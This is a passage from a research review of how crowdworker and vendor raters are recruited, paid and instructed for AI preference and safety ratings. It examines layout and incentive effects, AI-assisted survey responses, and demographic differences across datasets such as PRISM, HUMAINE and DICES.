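Developers used to publish more about their raters than they do now. Chalkidis found no further information about how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and its later models up to GPT-5. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 and in its 2026 system card, Anthropic names the kinds of task that workers do and says that data work platforms manage the workers. Google reported that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data creation and evaluation projects for Gemini. It is unclear whether those projects include collecting preferences for training.

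None of this is enough to compare a current rater pool with the public, even on age or education. Chalkidis found no figures on raters' politics for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including in the relatively detailed papers of 2022. General measures of openness don't fill the gap. AI companies' average score on the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to 40 out of 100 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), but the index covers many other subjects, and a company could raise its score without describing its raters.

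Human raters may matter less than they did, because developers such as Anthropic also train models on AI feedback, in which a model judges responses against written principles. This reduces the vendor pool's influence on values but shifts that influence to whoever writes the principles. Chalkidis found that developers often leave unclear who makes such decisions.

No one has shown that vendor raters share the liberal lean of workers on MTurk and Prolific, though both groups are highly educated. Vendors recruit differently, their workers include many mid-career professionals, and American party labels mean little for a team mostly from the Philippines, Bangladesh and other countries outside the US. The Outlier questionnaire had about 30 questions and took around ten minutes, but it did not include the ANES questions on party and ideology, which would have added perhaps another minute.

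## How do pay, task rules and instructions shape what raters say?

Experiments show that a task's instructions and layout can shift value-laden ratings by several percentage points or more. The evidence on pay is weaker. Workers report that the need to get paid pushes them towards the answer they think the requester (the person or company that posted the task) wants, but few experiments have measured how much this changes their ratings.

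### Pay, rejection and access to more work

A worker paid per task earns most by giving the quickest answer the requester will accept. This should make answers to value-laden questions more careless, but it gives workers no reason to lean towards approval or disapproval.

Higher pay may not be enough to ensure careful work. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, analysed survey answers from 148 MTurk workers. Of these, 73% said bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said higher pay did. But one described rushing through very well-paid tasks before other workers took them all. A registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, randomises base pay among about 4,000 people to test whether it affects their use of AI, but has not yet reported results.

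Rejection is a bigger threat than low pay. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) points out that a requester who rejects work doesn't pay for it but can still keep the data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites an estimate that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), workers recorded rejections by 10 of 72 requesters, four of whom rejected more than a quarter of the work.

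A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters use as a filter. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, admitted only workers with a rate of at least 95%. *PrivacyAlign* required at least 99%, so a worker with 200 past submissions would become ineligible at the third rejection.

Pay and task rules should affect the opinions workers give only if workers fear that an opinion could count as wrong, and some clearly do. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine MTurk workers about labelling misogynistic tweets. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because requesters refuse to pay for it. Another applied the requester's definition of hate speech even when she disagreed, since ignoring it could mean no more work from that requester. A third, with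 more than four years on the platform, felt secure enough to give his own view.

Workers may therefore shift their ratings towards what they think the requester believes. A worker who thinks an AI safety group is running the study might condemn a coercive agent more firmly than they would in private, while one who suspects an AI company is running it might judge the agent less harshly. This is plausible, but nine interviews can't show how far, or in which direction, it moves an average rating.

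Workers also look for clues about the requester's aims. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would help with confusing tasks such as subjective ratings, 69% wanted to know the purpose of the question. Knowing the purpose gives useful context on a factual task, but on an opinion question it may also hint at the answer the requester wants.

Workers on Prolific have less reason to fear rejection. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers. Researchers approved 99.7% of those completed without help from ChatGPT.

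Incentives can also affect what workers say about themselves. In Huang and colleagues' survey of MTurk workers, 52% said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, compared with 42% for gender and 32% for education. Privacy was the main reason they gave, and some worried that their education would count against them. This adds to the suspicion, raised by the nine-sample study, that some recorded demographics are false.

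### Bonuses for the expected answer

Some requesters pay a bonus for answers that match a reference, such as an expert's label or the majority's. This makes sense when a question has a correct answer. On a value-laden question, it pays people to predict what others think, so anyone with a minority view loses the bonus by answering honestly. Ratings should then cluster around the view workers think is most common, and the pool will look more united than it is.

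Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, ran one of the few experiments on incentives that used a subjective task. They paid 1,135 MTurk workers 50 cents to pick the main emotion behind each of 10 tweets, and offered a 10-cent bonus on randomly assigned terms. To earn it, some workers had to show "additional effort" and others had to satisfy experts or professors. The remaining three sets of terms rewarded agreement with other workers in some form.

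The terms made no detectable difference to agreement on easy tweets. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic tweets, agreement was highest among workers whose bonus required answers that matched other people's and were also "novel", and lowest among those who only had to show effort. A plain offer to pay for agreement did not clearly produce more agreement than the appeal to effort, so the exact wording mattered.

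The researchers also reported more "correct" answers under the most successful wording, but they defined the correct answer as the one workers chose most often. The experiment therefore shows that a small bonus can increase conformity when the answer is unclear. It did not test whether a bonus would do the same for moral approval, since workers were trying to identify the particular emotion a tweet's author had actually felt.

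Asking people to predict the majority's answer can have a similar effect. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which workers labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Their labels were more consistent when they had to answer as they thought most other workers would. This helps produce tidy labels, but it hides how many people hold a minority view.

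Test questions carry less risk if they cover only clear cases, because disputed items would remove dissenters as well as careless workers, as a hiring test can. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Two raters who see the same AI response and the same pair of buttons can be answering different questions, such as "Do you find this acceptable?" and "Does this break the policy below?"

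*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive tasks from prescriptive ones. A descriptive task collects the raters' own beliefs, so disagreement between them is part of the result. In a prescriptive task, raters apply a belief that someone else has written into the guidelines, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines were unclear.

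Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
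| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group had to apply criteria, but with so little guidance that its members disagreed as much as the people giving personal opinions, and about much the same posts. A task that asks raters to follow rules can therefore end up collecting mostly opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets in the field leave unclear which of the two raters were meant to do, which makes the labels hard to interpret as either.

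A rating made under detailed rules is a judgement about whether the rules were followed, not the rater's opinion of the behaviour. If 95% of raters report that an agent's threat broke a developer's policy, the policy is clear and the raters have read it, but they might all think the threat was justified. The values in such ratings come mainly from whoever wrote the policy, so it matters much less whether the raters resemble the public. Anthropic's early raters mostly decided for themselves what "harmless" meant, so their ratings were closer to opinions.

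Rules may also hide differences between groups of raters. In a separate part of Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, 109 MTurk workers labelled tweets first with brief instructions and then with specific categories and examples. With the brief instructions, women marked 42% of tweets as hate speech and men marked 31%. With the detailed guidance, there was no statistically significant difference, although a study this small could miss a modest difference.

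### Five layouts of the same task

Layout can change ratings even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 US workers on Prolific to judge whether tweets contained offensive language and whether they contained hate speech. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. They collected three judgments per tweet under each layout, for 3,000 tweets.

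| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

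Each share varied by about 7 points depending on the layout, which is not much smaller than the adjusted gap between MTurk workers and the public on the death penalty. The single screen produced the fewest marks of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The order of questions also affects raters' answers. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Tiredness could explain some of the order effects in the five-layout study, where people who judged every tweet for one label and then went through them again for another marked fewer tweets with whichever label came second.

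The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a language model on each layout's labels and tested it on labels from all five layouts. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others.

Survey researchers have long known that question wording and order also change the general public's answers, especially to opinion questions. If a labelling task and a public poll give different results, the format could account for part of the gap. A fair comparison requires both groups to answer the same questions in the same layout.

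Taking the difference between two ratings doesn't necessarily remove the effect of layout. In Kern and colleagues' results, the gap between the share marked offensive and the share marked hate speech ranged from 21 to 30 points depending on the layout. An overreach penalty could also shift if a layout affects ratings of the coercive act more than ratings of the permitted one.

The order of items and the use of pre-filled labels can also affect ratings, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a conference course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026). A judgment can shift towards or away from the previous item; for example, a mild overreach might look harmless straight after a story about blackmail. Raters who check a label that an AI has already filled in may defer to it too readily.

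### People who take surveys for a living

Payment attracts people who answer surveys for much of the day. *Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) studied them using web browsing records that participants agreed to share. There were three US samples, one each from Facebook advertisements, Lucid and the polling firm YouGov. The main definition of a professional, one of four tried, was someone who averaged more than 100 visits to survey sites per day online, including visits to sign up for surveys and collect rewards.

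| | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 707 | 957 | 2,222 |
| Share of web visits that went to survey sites | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Share who were professionals, depending on definition | 1.7–11.9% | 7.6–16.6% | 34.7–71.4% |
| How much faster the median professional finished | 13.4% | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| Share who tried to repeat at least one questionnaire | 26.7% | 15.3% | 71.5% |

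The repeated attempts are the most worrying result, because if they succeed, one person's opinion counts more than once and the sample is smaller than it appears. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues counted a return to the same questionnaire after at least an hour as an attempt, but could not tell whether the person completed it twice, since survey software can block a second try. On average, people tried to repeat only between 2% (YouGov) and 7% (Lucid) of their questionnaires.

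Apart from speeding, professionals showed little sign of giving worse data. They were not reliably more likely to pick the same option all the way down a grid of questions, and their answers were no less stable between survey waves. In two experiments in the Lucid sample, they responded like everyone else. The study also found few consistent demographic or political differences.

This is reassuring about raters' attention but less so about their value judgments, because someone who has learned what requesters like to hear could seem consistent by giving the same practised answer in every wave. The records also date from 2018 and 2019, and none of the samples came from MTurk or Prolific.

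### Answers written by language models

Survey respondents can ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers, or an AI agent can complete the whole survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an agent could pass standard quality checks almost every time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, objected in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent would also have to maintain a credible account on a platform that monitors for unusual behaviour.

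So far, AI agents appear to be rare outside MTurk. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% anywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like the work of older, cruder bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform mattered several times more than the flagged responses did.

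Prolific paid for that study and built its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's complaint that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool with them. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) also found that MTurk was by far the worst, using tests first tried on 211 people in person. On MTurk 41% of respondents failed, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% in person. Some of the online failures may have been people pasting text or looking up answers.

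The best evidence on how often workers use chatbots for their tasks comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% estimate could be too high for Prolific as a whole because the workers all used ChatGPT weekly, or too low because the study missed other chatbots.

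More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. This is especially problematic for ratings of AI, because a model's opinion of how AI should behave would be counted as a person's.

Higher estimates usually come from particular tasks or looser measures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, but people do that for many reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used stricter signs of AI use in a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 84% on MTurk.

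Two studies suggest that these responses can change survey results. The people Xu and Malkin flagged answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. However, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from MTurk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the differences may largely be between the platforms. Careless clicking could also explain them.

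Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding MTurk respondents who failed the tests for AI use cut the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. AI-generated answers seem to have raised the MTurk average, but people who use AI in surveys probably also find it more acceptable, so excluding them may remove real opinions as well as fake ones.

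Platforms have responded with more checks for AI-generated answers. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a tool for detecting AI-written answers to open-ended questions. A second tool, launched in February 2026, looks for non-human behaviour on every question, according to Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley. The company refunds twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues.

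Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin made this request to 50 Prolific workers and flagged none of them for AI use, compared with four people without the request, though the difference could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or as short as "yes" or "no".

Workers rarely lose pay for breaking the rules. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 AI-assisted submissions that researchers had already reviewed in studies that banned AI. The researchers had paid for all 60. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as judgements of AI behaviour usually do. Prolific's tool for open-ended text doesn't check these answers.

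## How much do different groups disagree when they rate AI responses?

Average ratings of AI responses differ somewhat by age, race and region, and age seems to matter most when people choose between chatbots. But people in the same group also disagree a great deal, so knowing someone's demographics doesn't help much to predict how they will rate a response.

Four projects supply most of the evidence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains crowdworkers' ratings of chatbots on personal and divisive subjects. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* uses a framework called HUMAINE to rank newer models with a much larger group of workers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports an international survey and introduces a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and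 colleagues, 2023) covers the safety of chatbot conversations.

| | PRISM | HUMAINE | Community Alignment survey | DICES (main US part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 Prolific workers born in 75 countries | 23,404 Prolific workers in the UK and US | 15,000 adults in five countries, from YouGov | 123 US crowdworkers |
| Traits matched or balanced | Age, ethnicity and gender (UK and US samples) | Age, ethnicity and politics | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | Age, race and gender |
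| Material | Their own conversations with 21 models | Their own conversations with 28 models, two at a time | Four prepared responses to each of 20 prompts | 350 existing conversations |
| Judgment | Score from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Better model, or a tie | Favourite response | Safe, unsafe or unsure |

### Who gets to choose the model

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something that divided people in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer with a slider. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good, so their scores reflect their own opinions.

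Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's matched samples for the UK and US, although both were somewhat skewed compared with recent census data. For other countries, they set up 33 separate studies so that the countries whose workers are most active would not dominate. The full sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in an AI model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over value alignment, where scores varied widely around an average of 54.

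Groups also ranked the models differently. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the ten leading models were hard to separate using samples of 100 people. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Claude 2 did well when participants could talk about anything and badly on controversial subjects, while Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did the reverse.

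Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a panel picks one model for everybody. They drew a panel from the US sample, found the model its members scored highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited different groups in the sample. They did this repeatedly for seven kinds of panel. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and the other three were 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They also ran the experiment on the UK sample.

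Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider group rated poorly, since a few people with unusual tastes can decide the result when only ten vote. Panels drawn from one group tended to make worse choices for people outside that group. For example, all-male US panels chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by panels of the same size drawn from everyone.

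The all-white panels of 100 seemed to choose better for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. This may be because most of the sample is white, so 100 white panellists measure the majority's preferences more precisely than a mixed panel can. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

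Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of producing a participant's favourite among the responses shown. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy everyone in a population.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 45% doesn't measure how far people disagree about values. Choosing at random among four responses would give each model 25%, so 45% makes this one a strong favourite. It might have won a majority against one other model instead of three. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people with identical tastes could favour different models because they asked about different things.

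The people left out of each panel were also Prolific workers, which is a more serious limit for judging rater pools. The experiment is good evidence that a panel's makeup affects other members of the same pool, but it doesn't show how well a Prolific panel's choice would suit people who would never join Prolific. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' incentives may not match those of wider populations. The panels also chose among finished models, so the experiment didn't test retraining a model on a rebalanced panel's ratings.

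### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

HUMAINE participants chatted with two unnamed models side by side, on a subject of their choice, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or called a tie, first on four qualities and then overall. The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Someone who belonged to several groups could take part once for each, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each trait. They also weighted the results to match census data.

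Age divided people most. In a list of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These average shifts are small, but some models moved much further. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

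Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them past several others. Some of the age effect may also come from what people chose to talk about, which HUMAINE did not control. In PRISM, older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did.

Politics could affect value-laden ratings more than the small shift in HUMAINE would suggest. About 72% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport and cooking. Democrats and Republicans have little reason to rate recipes differently.

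One of the four qualities, "Trust, Ethics & Safety", is closer to a value-laden judgment, and 65% of the comparisons on it were ties, compared with only 10% of the overall verdicts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* offers two explanations: the models may have become similarly safe, or ordinary conversations may give people too little to judge. The second alone would make the result uninformative about moral disagreement, because someone who has just discussed football with two chatbots has probably seen neither face an ethical choice. The researchers recommend scenarios designed to bring out such choices.

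All three authors work for Prolific, which sells demographically matched samples and so benefits if developers believe demographics matter. They released the data, so others can check the analysis. They did not stratify by education or gender, and their older participants were all Prolific users.

### When nobody offers the response a person wants

Raters can only choose from the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied how much this limits the preferences a dataset can record.

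YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the survey. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with public speaking or with talking to one's mother. One of the four responses to each prompt was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them.

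Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional to secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family and deference to authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- **Survival to self-expression.** Survival values put economic and physical security first. Self-expression values give priority to things like tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

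For instance, when someone writes about struggling with a loss, a traditional response might comfort them through their faith, while a secular one might tell them healing takes time.

On each scale, choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, choosing the balanced response scored 0.5, and choosing the response at the opposite end scored 0. Each person's score was the average across their choices. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place each answer relative to the balanced response.

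People's scores varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models' English answers were towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales. The researchers calculated the 41% figure by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than all 21 models, more survival-oriented than all of them, or both.

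This figure is rough because the main analysis excluded every case in which a participant picked the Llama default, which Americans did 61% of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, an American's score on each would rest on only about three choices. Someone choosing at random among the three remaining responses would get a score away from the midpoint about three times in four, so luck alone would make people look quite varied. The models' scores came from many more answers, so luck affected them much less. Americans' preference for the default also suggests that many people were happy with a typical chatbot answer, at least for everyday requests.

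Models offer a narrow range of answers, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the human scores. When a model generated four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Raters usually choose from sets like these. Even a perfectly representative panel could therefore fail to record religious people's preference for a religious answer, because the set didn't include one.

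Zhang, Milli and colleagues replaced the raters with a GPT-4o judge that picked the response closest to a given set of values. When they trained models on the judge's choices among the original PRISM responses, the models barely moved towards the target values, even though the judge applied those values consistently. The researchers then had a single model write four responses to each prompt, representing diverse values. Fine-tuning on choices from these sets produced models that beat the original model on the target values about 70% to 90% of the time.

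The same problem could affect ratings of coercion. If an AI agent makes a threat in every response, a rater who opposes all threats can only pick the mildest one, and the developer would record this as a preference for mild threats.

The survey also found much more disagreement within countries than between them. The two scales explain many of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but not for these prompts, perhaps because the World Values Survey asks about God and abortion, while these prompts were everyday requests. Established differences in social attitudes therefore may not carry over to ratings of AI.

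The 233,319 comparisons in the published Community Alignment dataset come from 3,603 annotators, not from the YouGov respondents. Meta hired these annotators through a data labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, which makes them closer to a vendor pool. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity but, unlike the survey, not on education or region.

PRISM asked participants to describe how an AI should behave in their own words rather than choose from a fixed list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value was requested by even a quarter of participants. Of the 11% of participants who mentioned safety guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest were mixed. Some people who wanted truthfulness asked for expert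 consensus, while others asked for facts that "political correctness" might suppress.

In PRISM, about 18% of respondents objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted the decision left to the person. This is the closest evidence in PRISM on attitudes to coercion. The true share who would object is presumably higher, because the answers averaged only 40 words and people may object to something without mentioning it. The coding was also uncertain, since two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

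### Safety ratings

DICES comes closer to measuring value-laden judgment because its conversations come from people trying to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something undesirable, often about race, politics or gender. Every rater judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

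Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for careless work. Of the ratings from the remaining 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Agreement within groups varied, and the researchers found that some demographic traits influenced safety ratings more than others.

According to *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data found that ratings varied with the combination of race and gender, with white men more likely to rate a conversation safe. The paper also reports that men and women as a whole rarely disagreed. A pool balanced on gender and race separately could therefore still have too many white men, and so rate too many conversations safe.

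The crowd also often disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts. Most raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Some of that gap may come from majority voting, since a conversation that 45% of raters found unsafe counts as safe. But the disagreement is lopsided enough to suggest that the experts applied a stricter standard. They write the guidelines for such ratings, and may have been applying company policy while the crowd relied on its own sense of harm. A developer that replaced its experts with a diverse crowd would therefore probably get a more permissive standard.

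### Variation within groups

People who share a race and gender can still disagree strongly about safety. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each of 112 DICES raters agreed with GPT-4, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Across all raters, these correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within the ten race-gender groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men, and was often larger than in the whole pool. It should have been much smaller within each group if race and gender explained the differences.

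This evidence is indirect, because two raters could agree with GPT-4 equally well while one marked far more conversations unsafe. The groups were also small, averaging about 11 people. Movva and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningful differences between groups in agreement with GPT-4. They suggest recording other traits, such as past experience of online harm.

Averaging ratings across a pool of this size can reliably identify which conversations its members find worse, even when individual raters disagree. The typical rater's judgments correlated only 0.51 with the average of all raters, but when Movva and colleagues split the pool randomly in half, the two halves' averages correlated 0.95.

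However, a correlation doesn't show whether two pools give similar ratings overall. If one pool marked every conversation unsafe 20 percentage points more often than another, the two would still correlate perfectly. The halves would also share any bias in who joined the pool, as with InstructGPT's held-out labelers. A high correlation is therefore better evidence of how people would rank several acts by an AI than of what share would accept any one of them.

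*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also found similar averages across groups. Its 550 raters, mostly from the US and UK, judged 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people per dilemma. They chose between two courses of action, one expressing a trait such as empathy and the other going against it. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit the fear to an equally frightened team.

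| Trait | Range across nationalities | Range across age groups | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 46–49% | 48–51% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46–50% | 46–51% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% in all | 41–47% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41–43% | 41–43% | 42% | 42% |

The percentages are the share of choices that expressed the trait. The biggest difference is 6 points on empathy, between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45 to 54. Taubenfeld and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that these preferences are fairly stable across demographic groups.

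Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreement between groups. If older people were more likely to advise confronting a colleague but less likely to advise confronting a boss, the two differences would cancel out. The set also deliberately included clear-cut cases in both directions, where everyone would be expected to agree. The breakdown covers only nationality, age and gender, so it can't show a divide by politics, religion or education.

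*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a study of whether language models can learn to predict individuals' ratings of text, likewise found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their ratings. It reports that earlier studies had conflicting results, which has led some researchers to study differences within demographic groups.

### How much demographics predict

Demographics can barely predict one person's rating and still affect a pool's average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of one group and 30% of an equally large group find an AI's behaviour unsafe. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation between individuals, since most people in both groups give the same answer. But a pool drawn only from the first group would produce a figure of 40%, when the figure for both groups combined is 35%.

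The resulting error is the difference in opinion between the groups multiplied by how far the pool's makeup is from the public's. In the 2013 comparison with the ANES, the share of liberals among MTurk workers was about 32 points too high. If liberals and everyone else differed by 10 points on whether an AI's act is acceptable, this excess would move the result by about 3 points, and a 30-point difference would move it by more than 9.

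How much a pool's demographics matter depends on how sharply the question divides groups. The evidence is best for choices between chatbots, where age makes a moderate difference and politics a small one. For safety ratings, race and gender in combination have some effect, but individuals vary too much for these traits to stand in for a person's views. For judgments of everyday dilemmas between people, nationality, age and gender make little difference on average.

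None of these results measures how much political or religious groups disagree about an AI that threatens someone for a good cause. HUMAINE recorded raters' politics, but mostly for conversations where politics had little reason to matter. The closest comparison is still the 2013 gap between MTurk workers and the public in views on the death penalty.

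## Do crowdworkers and population samples hold different views of AI?

In the fullest comparison, Prolific users and a broader sample of Americans answered most questions about AI differently. The Prolific users felt less threatened by AI and had less moral concern for it. Smaller comparisons suggest that crowdworkers and population samples rank mostly the same values highest, but that the share who hold a given view can differ by several percentage points or more.

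### One survey, two samples

The Sentience Institute, a research group interested in whether AI could deserve moral consideration, runs a survey of Americans called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the 2024 survey from 1,510 people on Prolific with those from 1,099 people recruited by Ipsos and other market research firms. The Prolific sample used the company's "Representative Sample" option. The Ipsos sample had quotas for age, sex, region, race, education and income. Both groups answered in November and December.

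The researchers weighted each sample to the census on the traits used to recruit it, so the weights for Prolific did not cover education or income. The two samples then differed significantly on 82% of the items. Their makeup before weighting was also quite different:

| | Census | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 32% (rescaled) | 39% | 51% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
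| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | – | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | – | 19% | 31% |
| None of the listed experiences with AI | – | 48% | 16% |

The published census shares for education add up to only 77.84%. Adults are about 78% of the US population, so the number of adults at each level was probably divided by a total that included children. As published, the shares put 25% of adults at bachelor's level or above. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% raises that to 32%. Compared with the rescaled figure, that share is about 6 points too high in the Ipsos sample and 19 points too high in the Prolific sample.

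The income figures are also odd, because a sample in which half the people have degrees should include more than 6% with high incomes. Some Prolific respondents may have reported their own income instead of their household's.

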